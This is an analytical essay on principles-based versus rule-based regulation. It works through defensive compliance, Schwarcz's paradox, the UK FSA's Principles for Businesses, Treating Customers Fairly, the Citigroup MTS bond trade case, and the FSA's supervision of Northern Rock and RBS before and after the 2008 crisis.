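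Within a large firm, the person who would take the blame for a breach may be spending other people's money. Suppose a compliance manager would lose their job if the regulator found a breach, but their pay does not depend on what the firm spends on care. This manager has a reason to choose the £7 million option even when the fine is £2 million and the firm would be better off spending £4 million. The reverse also happens. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs, and who expects to leave before any investigation ends, will want to spend £4 million even if the firm faces a £20 million fine.

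### When a firm buys records instead of safety

All the spending discussed so far reduces the hazard. The firm that spends £7 million is more cautious than the regulator wants, which wastes some money, but its customers or workers are safer. Spending on defensive compliance, by contrast, may protect only the firm.

Suppose the firm facing a £20 million penalty can also spend £1 million on records, such as an outside review, a lawyer's opinion and careful minutes. The records don't reduce the hazard, but they impress the tribunal enough to cut the chance of a breach finding to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. If the firm also spends £4 million on care, its chance of a breach finding is 7%, and its expected total cost is £6.4 million (£4 million + £1 million + 7% of £20 million). Without records, its lowest expected cost was £8 million.

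Anyone who saw only the firm's files would think it unusually careful. But the records have in effect cut a £20 million penalty to £2 million, so the firm takes as little care as the evader in the table. It spends £5 million in total, exactly what the regulator hoped for, but only £4 million of that goes on the hazard.

The firm's choice depends on how much the records reduce the chance of a breach finding. On these figures, it buys them if they reduce that chance by more than two thirds. If they reduce it by more than five sixths, the firm also cuts its spending on care to £4 million. Records are likely to make the most difference where inspectors judge mainly from documents. In New York nursing homes where a protocol required inspectors to assess bedsores from the patient's chart, a good chart could protect a home better than good treatment.

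The firm could choose differently because accidents also cost it money directly, through damaged equipment or lost customers. If cutting care from £7 million to £4 million added more than £1.6 million to these expected losses, the switch would lose the firm money. The firm could also choose differently because keeping records can itself reduce the hazard. Someone who has to write down how a process could fail may discover a failure nobody had considered. The same document can therefore be useful in one firm and purely defensive in another, which makes defensive compliance hard to detect from outside.

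### Schwarcz's paradox

Schwarcz (2008), in *The 'Principles' Paradox*, argues that a principle can turn into a rule that nobody intended. He starts from the usual view that principles come closer to a regulator's goals than rules do, but how much closer can depend on whether enforcement lets people feel safe using the freedom a principle gives them. People who cannot predict when they will be liable will probably follow the most conservative reading of the principle, especially if they are rich enough to be worth suing. They then treat that reading as a rule, and because the regulator never chose it, there is little reason to expect it to serve the regulator's purpose.

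Schwarcz was thinking of bond trustees, who act for many investors who cannot easily make decisions together. According to Alexander's *Principles v. Rules in Financial Regulation* (2009), Schwarcz's essay considers trustees who face full liability if they decide not to enforce all of the investors' claims over defaulted mortgage securities.

*Fiduciaries with Conflicting Obligations* (Schwarcz, 2010) describes how a similar fear affected servicers, the companies that collect mortgage payments for investors. A servicer agrees to act in the investors' "best interests". When a homeowner falls behind, reducing the debt or the interest rate may bring in more money than foreclosing, which means seizing and selling the house. But some investors own only the interest payments and others own only the repayments of the sum borrowed. Cutting the interest rate hurts the first group and cutting the debt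 hurts the second, so either choice may start a dispute. Schwarcz says that servicers were therefore simply foreclosing.

The servicer protects itself, but the investors may recover less and the homeowner loses the house. Like the compliance manager, the servicer avoids a penalty it fears while other people bear the losses.

The evidence that foreclosure was the wrong choice is mixed. Schwarcz cites the law professor Alan White, who studied almost 32,000 sales in June 2009 and found an average loss of 64.7% of the original loan. White concluded that many decisions to foreclose were not economically rational. But a large loss on a foreclosed house doesn't prove that easing the loan's terms would have led to a smaller loss, because the homeowner might have defaulted again. Schwarcz also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta paper indicating that at least some of the foreclosures made economic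 sense.

Another difficulty is that the argument assumes there is a most conservative reading to follow. Sometimes there isn't one. When Orion Finance Corporation, a large investment vehicle based in the Cayman Islands, defaulted, its senior investors wanted the trustee to foreclose on its assets at once. At the collapsed market prices this would have barely repaid them and left nothing for the subordinated investors, who stood behind them in the queue and wanted to wait for prices to recover. Either choice exposed the trustee to a claim from somebody. The English High Court held in 2008 that the trustee had to use its own discretion on behalf of both groups, but did not say how. (Schwarcz was an expert witness for the two institutions that held the subordinated securities.)

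In a case like this, trustees can protect themselves by getting someone else to decide. Schwarcz reports that trustees and others in their position were going to court more often to find out what their duties were, and that some tried to rely on legal opinions instead of business judgement. A legal opinion used this way is like the £1 million of records above, because it protects the trustee without recovering more money.

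The paradox also arises only if people take liability seriously. Black, who credits the idea to Schwarcz, warns that regulators too can become cautious, particularly when there is little political support for tough enforcement. If firms notice this, their expected penalty falls and they behave more like the evader in the table.

### Does protecting good faith also protect evaders?

As a remedy, Schwarcz proposes a regime that lets people exercise judgement in good faith without fear of liability. One objection is that evaders would also claim good faith.

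We can test this objection with the figures in the table. Suppose the penalty is £20 million and the tribunal excuses 90% of the firms it finds in breach, whatever they spent on care. Every firm's expected penalty falls to a tenth of what it was, as if the penalty were £2 million, so the cheapest choice is again to spend £4 million. In this case the objection is right, and the remedy has replaced over-compliance with evasion.

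Now suppose the tribunal can partly tell firms apart. It still excuses 90% of those that spent £5 million or more, but only half of those that spent £4 million. The expected total cost of spending £4 million is then £11 million, compared with £5.8 million for spending £5 million. Spending £6 million or £7 million also costs more than £5.8 million, so the firm spends £5 million, as the regulator wanted. The tribunal does not have to be very perceptive, because £5 million would still be the cheapest choice if it excused as many as 87% of the firms that spent £4 million.

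This makes the remedy look better than the objection suggests, but only if firms that took care can show good faith more easily than firms that didn't. If firms prove good faith with paperwork, an evader can buy the paperwork, and may end up with a better file than an honest firm that spent its money on reducing the hazard. Enron could have pointed to its auditor's review of Chewco. A defence that required full disclosure to advisers would have excluded Enron if it hid the cash security from the auditor, but someone would still have had to discover the omission, which in Enron's case happened years later.

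Calfee and Craswell's analysis suggests an alternative that does not require judging motives. The law could set a low penalty for a slight breach and raise it as the harm grows. An honest firm that narrowly misjudged the standard would then lose little, while a firm that ignored it would lose a lot. They derive the best starting point for such a penalty, but calculating it requires knowing how the chance of liability changes near the right level of care. If the starting point is too low, firms under-comply. The tribunal must also estimate the expected harm from a given level of care, which is difficult when nobody understands the hazard well. A safe harbour would avoid that problem for the conduct it covers, but it would bring back a rule.

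### Do specific instructions make people do less?

If precise instructions made people less committed to a task, vague duties would have an advantage that the model leaves out. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, tested something close to this by asking people to edit a document. They varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they mentioned good faith, and whether participants' work was reviewed, which made eight versions. Because participants could make many kinds of edits, the researchers could measure performance separately from compliance with the instructions.

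Boussalis and colleagues expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but harm performance and trust. They expected detailed instructions to work better with an appeal to good faith, because the detail would tell people what to aim for and the appeal would strengthen their commitment. Their main reported result was that detailed instructions led to better performance than vague ones, which they link to people needing information and guidance when editing.

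This is evidence against the idea that detailed instructions always make people do the minimum, at least when they don't already know what good work looks like. It supports giving exact instructions to someone like the workshop owner who has never heard of a solvent. It is much weaker evidence about firms that evade or over-comply, because a person who misreads editing instructions doesn't risk anything like a £20 million penalty and has little to gain from finding a loophole.

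The lease experiments by Agoglia and colleagues seem to show the opposite, but the executives in them were experienced, and their company stood to gain from aggressive reporting. The two results are consistent if detail helps both people who want to do a task well but don't know how and people who understand the task but would prefer to avoid it.

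## How did the UK Financial Services Authority regulate by principles?

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) inherited its principles from the Securities and Investments Board, which had issued them partly to establish its authority over several self-regulatory organisations. The Financial Services Act 1986 had split the supervision of investment firms between the Board and these organisations, and was deliberately vague about which should dominate. The Board could recognise an organisation if its rulebook protected investors as well as the Board's own did. After that, the Board could not order the organisation to change a rule. It could only withdraw recognition, which was a drastic step.

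After long disputes, the government amended the Act to let the Board issue principles that bound every authorised firm and designate "core rules" that the self-regulators had to include in their own rulebooks. Black concludes that the Board wrote its ten principles mainly to settle its power over the self-regulators. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) dates the first principles to 1990, although Black elsewhere gives 1992.

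The FSA expanded the ten into eleven Principles for Businesses. Principle 2 reads, "A firm must conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence". Principle 3 requires reasonable care in organising the business, with adequate systems for managing risk. Principle 6 is the duty of fair treatment that Black used in the order-handling example. The FSA could fine a firm for breaching a principle but had to show that the firm was at fault. Customers could not sue over a breach.

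At first the FSA played down this power. In 1999 its chairman, Howard Davies, told London's investment banks to expect few cases that rested on a principle alone. *Principles based regulation* (Black, 2007) quotes the chief executive, John Tiner, as saying in June 2006 that this was no longer the leadership's position and that the FSA intended to bring more such cases.

### The 2007 paper and the contest with New York

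In April 2007 the FSA set out its policy in a paper called *Principles-Based Regulation: Focusing on the Outcomes that Matter*. It gave four reasons for relying more on principles: effectiveness, durability, accessibility and substantive compliance.

The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct such as misselling, the sale of unsuitable financial products. The blog post *Principles Based Regulation* (2011) quotes the FSA's complaint about the "ever-expanding rule books" of its predecessors and its own Handbook. But those predecessors had also issued principles, and the Handbook contained all eleven of the FSA's own principles. The failures were therefore evidence against a mixture of rules and principles, and did not show that fewer rules would have worked better.

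Supporters argued that principles would be more durable because requirements about results would need less rewriting as products changed. They also argued that principles would encourage substantive compliance, because firms with less text to study would pay more attention to its purpose. Both arguments are plausible and consistent with the weaknesses of detailed rules in accounting and nursing-home inspection.

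The claim that principles would be more accessible held up less well. According to Compliance Week, the FSA said that thousands of rules could be "bewildering" for smaller firms. Yet the FSA's *Industry panel highlights the challenges faced by smaller firms* records that many of these firms, which made up about 90% of those it regulated, still felt overwhelmed by the "demands and uncertainties" of the new approach, according to their panel's report for 2007/08. The eleven principles are short, but a small firm may not have anyone who can work out what they require.

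The FSA also offered firms an incentive. Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise* reported that well-run firms might get lighter supervision and lower capital requirements, which would let them hold a smaller financial cushion against losses.

Black accepts that the FSA may have believed its four reasons but says principles were also a way for London to compete with New York for business. A report that New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer had commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey recommended that the United States adopt principles for both its regulators and its firms. US Treasury Secretary Hank Paulson also suggested moving towards the British approach. Others in America were less impressed. Newspapers quoted Roel Campos, a member of the US securities regulator, comparing London's junior stock market to a casino, though he later said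 they had taken his words out of context.

The written rules changed less than this rhetoric implied. The FSA planned to roughly halve the length of its conduct of business rulebook, according to Investment Executive, and it reduced its money-laundering rules to two pages. Black calls the money-laundering cut "low hanging fruit", because the old rules had mostly repeated legislation and industry guidance. European law required the FSA to keep many detailed provisions, and the Handbook still ran to several thousand pages.

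### Treating Customers Fairly

The FSA's main example of principles-based regulation was an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly, which it built on Principle 6. It began with gentle encouragement in the early 2000s. By July 2006 the FSA had defined six outcomes for firms to achieve:

- Fair treatment is central to the firm's culture, and customers can be confident of this.
- The firm designs products for identified groups of consumers and aims its marketing at those groups.
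- Customers get clear information before, during and after the sale.
- Any advice is suitable for the customer's circumstances.
- Products and service are as good as the firm led customers to expect.
- Customers who want to switch, claim or complain face no unreasonable barriers.

Firms had to decide what fair treatment meant in their own business, look for gaps, plan how to close them and monitor the results. They also had to produce management information, such as internal reports and figures, to show that they were achieving the outcomes. The FSA wanted this evidence for every stage of a product's life, including its design, marketing, sales commissions and service after the sale. Regulators had previously paid little attention to product design, except in regulated funds.

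The FSA could not leave the meaning of "fair" entirely to firms, as a dispute over customer satisfaction surveys shows. Some firms wanted to use these surveys as evidence that their products were suitable. The FSA objected that financial products are opaque, so a customer may be satisfied with an unsuitable one. The problem might not show up in a survey until years later, when the product failed to pay out as expected.

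The FSA introduced all this without making a new rule. It relied on speeches, progress reports, examples of good and bad practice, supervisory visits and the threat of enforcement. Black and colleagues worried that this let the FSA avoid the public consultation and cost-benefit analysis that the law required for new rules. (Hopper and Band worked at Herbert Smith, a law firm.)

It also left firms unsure which expectations were binding. The FSA set a deadline of the end of March 2007 for firms to be putting their programmes into effect. It confirmed only that month, in a speech, that a firm that missed the deadline would face closer supervision but would not automatically breach Principle 6. Even experts differed over whether the FSA required "mystery shopping", in which someone poses as a customer to test sales staff. Black and colleagues wrote in 2007 that the FSA had not mandated it but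 that firms were coming to see it as a requirement. In 2010 Black described these checks as mandatory.

Treating Customers Fairly was therefore much more intrusive than "light touch" suggests. It is less clear whether it helped customers. Black wrote in 2008 that it was too early to know if it had reduced misselling.

### Citigroup's bond trades

Citigroup's London traders found a weakness in MTS, an electronic platform on which banks traded European government bonds. MTS required dealers to post prices at which they would buy and sell, so many firm offers were always visible. Traders normally accepted these offers one at a time. The Citigroup team reconfigured its software to accept offers for many bonds almost simultaneously and nicknamed the strategy "Dr Evil".

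The FSA's *Final Notice* (2005) describes the trading on 2 August 2004. The traders spent just over an hour buying bond futures, contracts whose prices move closely with those of the bonds, and both prices rose. They then sent MTS 188 orders in 18 seconds and sold about €11.3 billion of bonds, close to an average day's trading on the platform. Sales elsewhere brought the total to €12.9 billion. They had meant to sell €8–9 billion but had assumed that 20–30% of their orders would fail. Within an hour they bought back €3.8 billion of bonds, some at lower prices than they had sold them for.

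Before the sale, dealers were offering to trade about €12.4 billion of the bonds that Citigroup targeted. Ten minutes later the figure was €195 million. The most heavily traded bonds recovered within two and a half hours, but some dealers stayed away for up to three days.

The FSA made Citigroup give up its £9.96 million profit from the trade and pay a further £4 million penalty. It found that the bank had breached Principle 2 by not properly considering how the trade could affect MTS, and Principle 3 through poor controls. It called the bank careless but not reckless and did not accuse it of manipulating the market.

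Citigroup maintained that it had broken no rules. The only specific rule it had broken was a registration requirement at Eurex, the German futures exchange, which fined the bank €5,000 because one of its traders was not properly registered, according to GlobalCapital's *FSA sends confusing signal with £14m Citigroup fine*. But MTS's appeals committee found that the bank had also breached MTS's general requirements to act with professionalism and diligence, avoid harming the smooth operation of the market, and ensure that its traders knew the rules. The committee suspended Citigroup from MTS's Italian market for a month, according to Mondo Visione's *MTS Wise Men Committee (Appeals Board, Collegio Di Probiviri)* (2005).

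Two days after the trade, MTS introduced a bright-line rule capping how much anyone could sell in two minutes. If the regime had consisted only of specific rules, this one would have come too late to use against Citigroup. Black considers one of the main advantages of principles to be that regulators can use them against conduct no rule-maker had imagined.

The penalty may have been too small to deter similar trades. It left Citigroup £4 million worse off than if it had never traded. But a bank that expected the same £9.96 million profit, and the same £13.96 million penalty if the FSA found a breach, would still gain on average if it put the chance of that finding below 71% (9.96 ÷ 13.96). This calculation leaves out bad publicity and the suspension, which may have mattered more to Citigroup than the £4 million.

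### Did the FSA enforce principles retrospectively?

Critics said the FSA had punished Citigroup under a standard it made up afterwards. In *FSA Fine on Citigroup is total nonsense*, the finance professor Varma argued that the FSA had lacked either the evidence or the courage to allege manipulation, and so had used principles that were irrelevant to the case.

The FSA answered that a breach must be predictable at the time. Tiner explained that a firm did not have to know it was in breach, but must have been able to realise the risk if it had "applied [its] mind to the question". The FSA said the disruption to MTS was foreseeable, and the evidence supports this. The traders' software showed how much they were about to sell, and an email one trader sent two weeks earlier listed damage to the market among the likely effects, though not all of the team had seen it.

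However, a firm can foresee disruption without foreseeing a breach. MTS obliged dealers to honour their prices, and Citigroup could reasonably have thought that any harm was the dealers' problem. The case under Principle 3 is much easier to defend. A senior manager had approved a position equivalent to 25,000–40,000 futures contracts, and the traders built one of about 55,000. Nobody consulted the compliance, legal or independent risk staff. A large bank should not need a detailed rule to see that these controls were inadequate.

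The ruling also gave other firms little guidance. Black and colleagues read it as creating a duty not to disrupt orderly markets, and doubted that such a duty would have survived a public consultation. GlobalCapital read it more narrowly, as a duty to think about disruption beforehand, and asked whether the same trade would have been acceptable with proper oversight. The FSA's spokesperson would only repeat that the bank had been careless.

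Two other cases that Black and colleagues mention are more worrying. The FSA penalised the building society Nationwide partly for not following a report on information security that had never been formal guidance. It also penalised Deutsche Bank for breaking rules that did not apply to the transaction but that the bank's internal policy required it to follow. If a firm can be punished for missing a standard it adopted voluntarily, it has a reason to set lower ones.

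Black calculates from the FSA's annual reports that the share of enforcement actions based only on principles rose from 30% in 2006/07 to 44% in 2007/08. The FSA used its formal powers in 110 of the investigations it closed in 2006/07, according to Wired-Gov's *FSA publishes Annual Report for 2006/07*, and in 153 of those it closed in 2007/08, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority publishes annual report for 2007/08*. If Black's percentages refer to these cases, the number based only on principles roughly doubled, from about 33 to 67.

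This fits the policy that Tiner announced, but two years of data are weak evidence of a trend. The mix of cases also changed: the FSA resolved no market conduct cases in 2007/08, and it banned 30 individuals from regulated work, up from ten. Total fines fell from £14.66 million to £4.45 million even as the FSA used principles more.

Firms were still uneasy. When the FSA consulted on its enforcement policy in 2007, it met "considerable opposition" and attributed much of it to uncertainty about how it would enforce principles. The FSA's *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual and the Enforcement Guide* (2007) lists concerns about how far public statements and earlier settlements would count in later cases.

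### Close supervision of sales, deference to banks

The FSA supervised large banks very differently from firms that sold to the public. Treating Customers Fairly covered only retail customers, because the FSA had drafted Principle 6 so that "customers" excluded the professional clients of investment banks. In wholesale banking, supervisors checked that a bank had suitable structures, procedures and reporting lines, but they did not think it was their job to question its business strategy.

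Lord Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, explained the reasons to a parliamentary committee in 2009. He said that regulators in several countries had believed that markets corrected themselves and that managers were the best judges of their own risks. He also said that British politicians had asked the FSA why it was being "so heavy and intrusive", rather than pressing it to look harder at banks' business models. Turner had an interest in spreading the blame, but Black's account of the FSA's priorities is similar.

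Black adds that misselling had a long history in Britain and that its victims were voters. Retail firms also could not easily move abroad to escape supervision, whereas London was competing with New York for wholesale business. The FSA's staffing reflected these priorities. Before the crisis, about 60% of its resources went to the divisions that dealt with business conduct and 40% to those that checked whether firms were financially sound. It later reversed the proportions.

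The Citigroup case is consistent with this, although it concerned wholesale trading. The FSA acted in that case after the damage was obvious and several governments were angry, whereas under Treating Customers Fairly it questioned firms about products before any customer had complained.

Black suggests that the FSA's problem may have been that it was "not principles based enough", because its supervisors never applied the methods of Treating Customers Fairly to the soundness of banks. Principle 3 already required adequate risk management, so supervisors could have asked a bank to show how it would survive if its lenders withdrew their funding, much as they asked retail firms to show that a product suited the people who bought it.

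## Did the 2008 financial crisis discredit principles-based regulation?

British banks began to fail within months of the FSA's 2007 policy paper, and critics blamed principles-based regulation. Some argued that it caused the failures, others only that it allowed them. Defenders replied that the choice between principles and detailed rules made no difference, or that the FSA had never really applied its principles to the big banks. These claims need different evidence, and the official reports support some much better than others.

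### Northern Rock and the Royal Bank of Scotland

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, had grown mainly through short-term borrowing from other financial institutions rather than deposits. That lending dried up in August 2007, according to an American embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The bank sought emergency help from the Bank of England, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government nationalised it in February 2008. The authorities were badly prepared. The NAO's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* records that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had found gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank in 2004 but had not made closing them a priority.

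The FSA had not been worried about Northern Rock. About eighteen months before the run, one of its panels lengthened the gap between the bank's major risk reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. Supervisors were still supposed to watch the bank on a "close and continuous" basis, but Black describes their monitoring as remote and ad hoc, and says the rest of the FSA assumed they were doing far more than they were.

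The FSA's internal auditors reviewed the Northern Rock case and published a summary in March 2008. They found that too few supervisors were working on the bank and that they had paid too little attention to its business model as markets worsened. Managers had not properly checked the supervisors' work, and nobody had kept a record of some key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. Hector Sants, chief executive since the summer of 2007, accepted that the supervision was below standard but thought it "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The FSA's board promised better execution and confirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation", according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance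 supervision*.

Bad execution was a much less convincing explanation for the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). In 2007 RBS led a group of banks that bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, paying mostly with short-term debt. In April 2007 ABN AMRO had given it only "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, RBS could borrow little except overnight, and by 7 October it depended on emergency help from the Bank of England. The government invested £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse, a stake worth about £20 billion by December 2011.

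These details come from the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), which judged the supervisors very differently than the Northern Rock review had. It found that, with one exception, the team of six had largely done what their managers expected, and concluded that the FSA's whole approach to supervising large banks had been flawed.

### Sants's speech and intensive supervision

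On 12 March 2009 Sants said in a speech that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". The law firm Katten published long extracts from the speech, in which he also said that people should be "very frightened of the FSA". Compliance Week reported that he had signalled the end of the principles-based philosophy.

Sants said of the FSA's old approach, "We have not jettisoned it, but we have adapted it," according to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*. He thought principles alone could never be enough, partly because European law required detailed rules and partly because some areas, such as the financial soundness of banks, needed them. He preferred the label "outcomes-focused regulation", but the eleven principles stayed in the Handbook.

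His remark about people without principles also describes RBS poorly. FSA investigators found many bad decisions there, but not enough evidence of dishonesty or incompetence to bring a case with a reasonable chance of success. Directors who sincerely overestimate their bank can be as dangerous under principles-based regulation as dishonest ones, because they too will assure a supervisor that the risks are under control.

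The larger change was the move to what the FSA called intensive supervision. Supervisors would question a bank's strategy and whether its business model could last, and could demand more capital if they thought it couldn't. Sants described this as making "judgments on the judgments of senior management". The FSA set out to hire 280 more people, a 30% increase in its supervisory staff, and by 2011 the team supervising RBS had grown from six to 23.

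The FSA also began to interview candidates for senior jobs at banks about their competence. Its approval had mostly been an administrative check for matters such as criminal convictions, including driving offences. Between October 2008 and January 2010 it held 332 interviews and rejected 25 applicants, or about 7.5%, and Black mentions anecdotal evidence that it refused to shortlist even more candidates. Fines rose by 53% in 2009–10. A new policy then allowed fines of up to 20% of a firm's revenue from the business concerned, and up to 40% of an individual's pay.

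These figures measure the regulator's effort, not whether banks became safer. The FSA also had little time to show results, because in April 2013 the government replaced it with two bodies, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which deals mainly with how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Lord Turner, the FSA's last chairman, hoped that a separate body would stay focused on soundness even in calm periods. The FSA's board had not done so, and only one of the 61 major topics it discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks.

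### Trust, firms' own controls and political pressure

Principles-based regulation requires firms and regulators to trust each other. A firm has to believe that the regulator won't punish an honest and reasonable misreading. The regulator has to believe much of what the firm tells it, because the firm knows far more about its own business. Black argues that without this trust, principles-based regulation has little room to operate in practice. She thought the loss of trust after the crisis might be fatal to the approach.

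Before the crisis the FSA gave lighter treatment to firms it considered well run. It called this a "regulatory dividend", and RBS received one in both 2006 and 2007. The FSA later admitted that this rewarded banks for cooperation and controls that should have been the minimum. It also had weak grounds for thinking RBS was well run. Supervisors judged senior managers largely by how well they engaged with the FSA's priorities at the time, including Treating Customers Fairly. From 2004 to 2007 RBS resisted requests for private one-to-one meetings with its non-executive directors, the outsiders who are supposed to challenge management. Yet the FSA assessed the bank's governance as effective in its letters of 2006 and 2007.

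Supervisors also relied on RBS's own audit, compliance and risk departments to find problems. In April 2007, as RBS prepared its bid for ABN AMRO, an FSA panel decided that risk management was not a high priority for that year's review. The supervisors did not discover the serious weaknesses in how RBS's investment bank measured and reported its risks.

British politicians were pressing the FSA to be lenient. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That same month the prime minister, Tony Blair, complained in a speech about heavy-handed supervision. The FSA's chairman wrote to reassure him, and mentioned that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks.

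Principles may make a regulator more vulnerable to this kind of pressure, since it can become more lenient without changing its rulebook. But inspectors can go easy on firms that break detailed rules too, as American state agencies seem to have done with workplace safety when unemployment rose. Politicians can also press for the rules themselves to be weak. The FSA thought it "almost certain" that tougher capital requirements would have met extensive complaints if it had proposed them before the crisis. The FSA had an obvious interest in saying so, but the politicians' speeches make the claim believable.

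The aftermath of RBS's failure offers a better argument against principles. Principle 2 already required firms to act with "due skill, care and diligence", but the FSA's lawyers thought a case against the bank over its checks on ABN AMRO would have had a minimal chance of success. There were no codes or standards for judging whether such checks were adequate, and RBS had done about as much as other bidders do in a contested takeover.

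The FSA had used Principle 2 successfully against Citigroup, whose bond trade was unusual and did visible damage within minutes. The principle is much harder to use when a whole industry is careless in the same way, because a firm can defend its conduct as normal. For takeovers, the FSA recommended something closer to a rule, which would require banks to get the regulator's formal approval for any major acquisition.

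### Black's and Ford's defences

Black suggests that the FSA was not principles-based enough with banks, and also points out that the crisis tested a wide range of regulatory techniques around the world and that "all of them failed at least once". This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects principles because of a single failure, but it doesn't establish which technique fails least often or does the least damage when it fails.

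The Canadian legal scholar Ford (2010) gives a fuller defence of principles-based regulation in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*. She argues that many of the worst problems began in products sold privately, outside the normal protections of securities law, and among barely regulated institutions. Those problems reflect gaps in what regulation covered rather than flaws in how its requirements were worded.

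Ford also distinguishes principles-based regulation from self-regulation. Principles-based regulation turns into self-regulation if the regulator has too few staff, poor information or too much faith in the industry, because firms then decide alone what a principle requires. The FSA division that dealt with large retail banks lost about twenty staff between 2004 and 2008, while also handling new capital rules and Treating Customers Fairly. Ford concludes that giving firms more freedom over the details may require more supervisors.

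Her other explanation, which draws on Schwarcz, is complexity. Banks bundled loans into complicated securities and sold them in markets so closely connected that trouble in one quickly spread to others. Some of the complexity was deliberate: firms designed products that were hard to compare so that regulators wouldn't understand them. A supervisor who doesn't understand a product can't judge whether the bank's reading of "adequate" risk management is reasonable.

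Parts of this defence are hard to test. If principles-based regulation "as properly understood" always includes a capable and sceptical regulator, then any failure can be blamed on the regulator rather than the principles. Ford concedes, however, that the crisis challenges the practice of leaving details to industry, and she suggests that bright-line rules may suit capital requirements better.

### Did regimes with more rules do better?

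American securities regulation is the usual example of a rule-heavy system that also failed. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a voluntary programme to oversee large investment banks. According to Ford, the programme's seven staff were responsible for five firms and completed no inspections in the eighteen months before one of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed.

However, this programme let the banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. It was closer to the FSA's reliance on firms' controls than to a detailed rulebook, so it is weak evidence that detailed rules failed. It does show that leaving the details to firms without checking them is dangerous, even in a country known for its rules.

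International capital rules are a better test. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Under the Basel II agreement, the requirement was a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted for risk. To use invented figures, suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans and needs capital worth 4% of its risk-weighted assets. With a risk weight of 50%, it needs £2 billion. If its model produces a weight of 25%, it needs only £1 billion for the same loans, and losing 1.5% of them would exceed that capital. The percentage was a precise rule, but large banks could use their own models to help set the risk-weighted total it applied to.

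Capital rules were far too weak for RBS. The FSA estimated that the bank's core capital at the end of 2007 would have been about 2% of risk-weighted assets under the stricter definition regulators adopted after the crisis. The new standard would require a bank of its kind to hold at least 9.5% in normal times. The FSA believed RBS could not have launched its bid for ABN AMRO under that standard. The 2% estimate does not account for how RBS might have adapted, for example by raising more capital earlier, but the gap is very large.

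Rules about liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes on time, had a simpler flaw. The FSA's main test covered only sterling, so it missed RBS's heavy short-term borrowing in other currencies. The FSA had recognised problems with the test in 2003 but decided the next year not to consult on changing it, partly because capital reform took priority.

Detailed rules also took up supervisors' attention. *The Turner Review*, Lord Turner's official study of the crisis, published in March 2009, describes how the FSA and the banks committed large numbers of skilled staff to introducing Basel II while neglecting liquidity and the risks in banks' trading. Routine monitoring made this worse, because a central department at the FSA checked banks' regular returns and told supervisors about breaches, so a bank that stayed within the weak limits attracted little attention.

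Turner's team also compared how four countries supervised their banks.

| Country | Supervision of banks | Effect of the crisis by March 2009 | Measures that may have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Intensive, more rule-based | Severe | None identified |
| Spain | Intensive, more rule-based | Milder | Reserves built up in good years |
| Canada | Closer to Britain's, with few supervisors per bank | Milder | A limit on total borrowing; compulsory insurance for mortgages with small deposits |
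| United Kingdom | Less intensive | Severe | None identified |

One American agency alone kept more than thirty examiners on site at a bank the size of Citibank, and they looked at individual loan files. A major British bank would have 10 to 20 supervisors even after the FSA's expansion, none of them permanently on site. But *The Turner Review* finds that the American system did no better than the British one at preventing bank failures. This is a problem for both critics of principles and Ford, because it suggests that having enough supervisors doesn't help much if they examine the wrong things or share the industry's assumptions.

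Four countries can't establish a pattern, and the comparison was made before Spain's banks needed a European rescue in 2012. Canada's experience may still be useful, because its supervisors worked much like Britain's but also had a few firm numerical limits. A limit on total borrowing relative to capital does not depend on risk weights, so the bank in the example above could not have halved its capital requirement by changing its model.

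### What the official reports support

The official reports give little support to the claim that principles caused the failures. According to Finextra's *FSA publishes report into failure of RBS*, the FSA ultimately blamed the collapse of RBS on poor decisions by the bank's managers and board. The FSA considered its own supervision less important than weak international standards. Mondo Visione's *The Financial Services Authority Publishes "The Turner Review"* (2009) summarises the review's underlying causes as imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and deficient rules on capital and liquidity. The FSA was partly judging itself in both reports, so we should be careful with any ranking that puts its supervision low, but both reports criticise that supervision at length.

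The claim that the FSA's version of principles-based regulation permitted the failures has much better support. The FSA lists its "principles-based" approach as part of the philosophy behind its supervision of RBS, along with risk-based priorities, the regulatory dividend and reliance on senior managers. Most of the specific criticisms concern the dividend and the reliance on managers, and supervisors could have dropped both without changing any of the principles. But the FSA introduced the dividend as part of its move towards principles, and any regime that leaves the details to firms will tend to rely on their managers unless the regulator deliberately tests what they say.

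The claim that principles were irrelevant is partly right, because Turner's comparison suggests that the style of supervision did not determine which countries' banks failed. But it would be wrong to conclude that supervision made no difference at RBS, where the FSA accepted assurances it could have tested and later found that it had not challenged the bank enough.

Whether the FSA applied its principles to banks depends on the bank and on what counts as applying them. Supervisors did not follow the FSA's prescribed approach at Northern Rock, but they mostly did at RBS. The FSA had called that approach principles-based, so it can't disown it. Black means a more demanding, substantive kind of principles-based regulation. The FSA did little of this with banks' capital or funding before 2007, and Sants's intensive supervision was closer to it than the approach it replaced. The crisis therefore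 provides little evidence of how well Black's version would work for banks.

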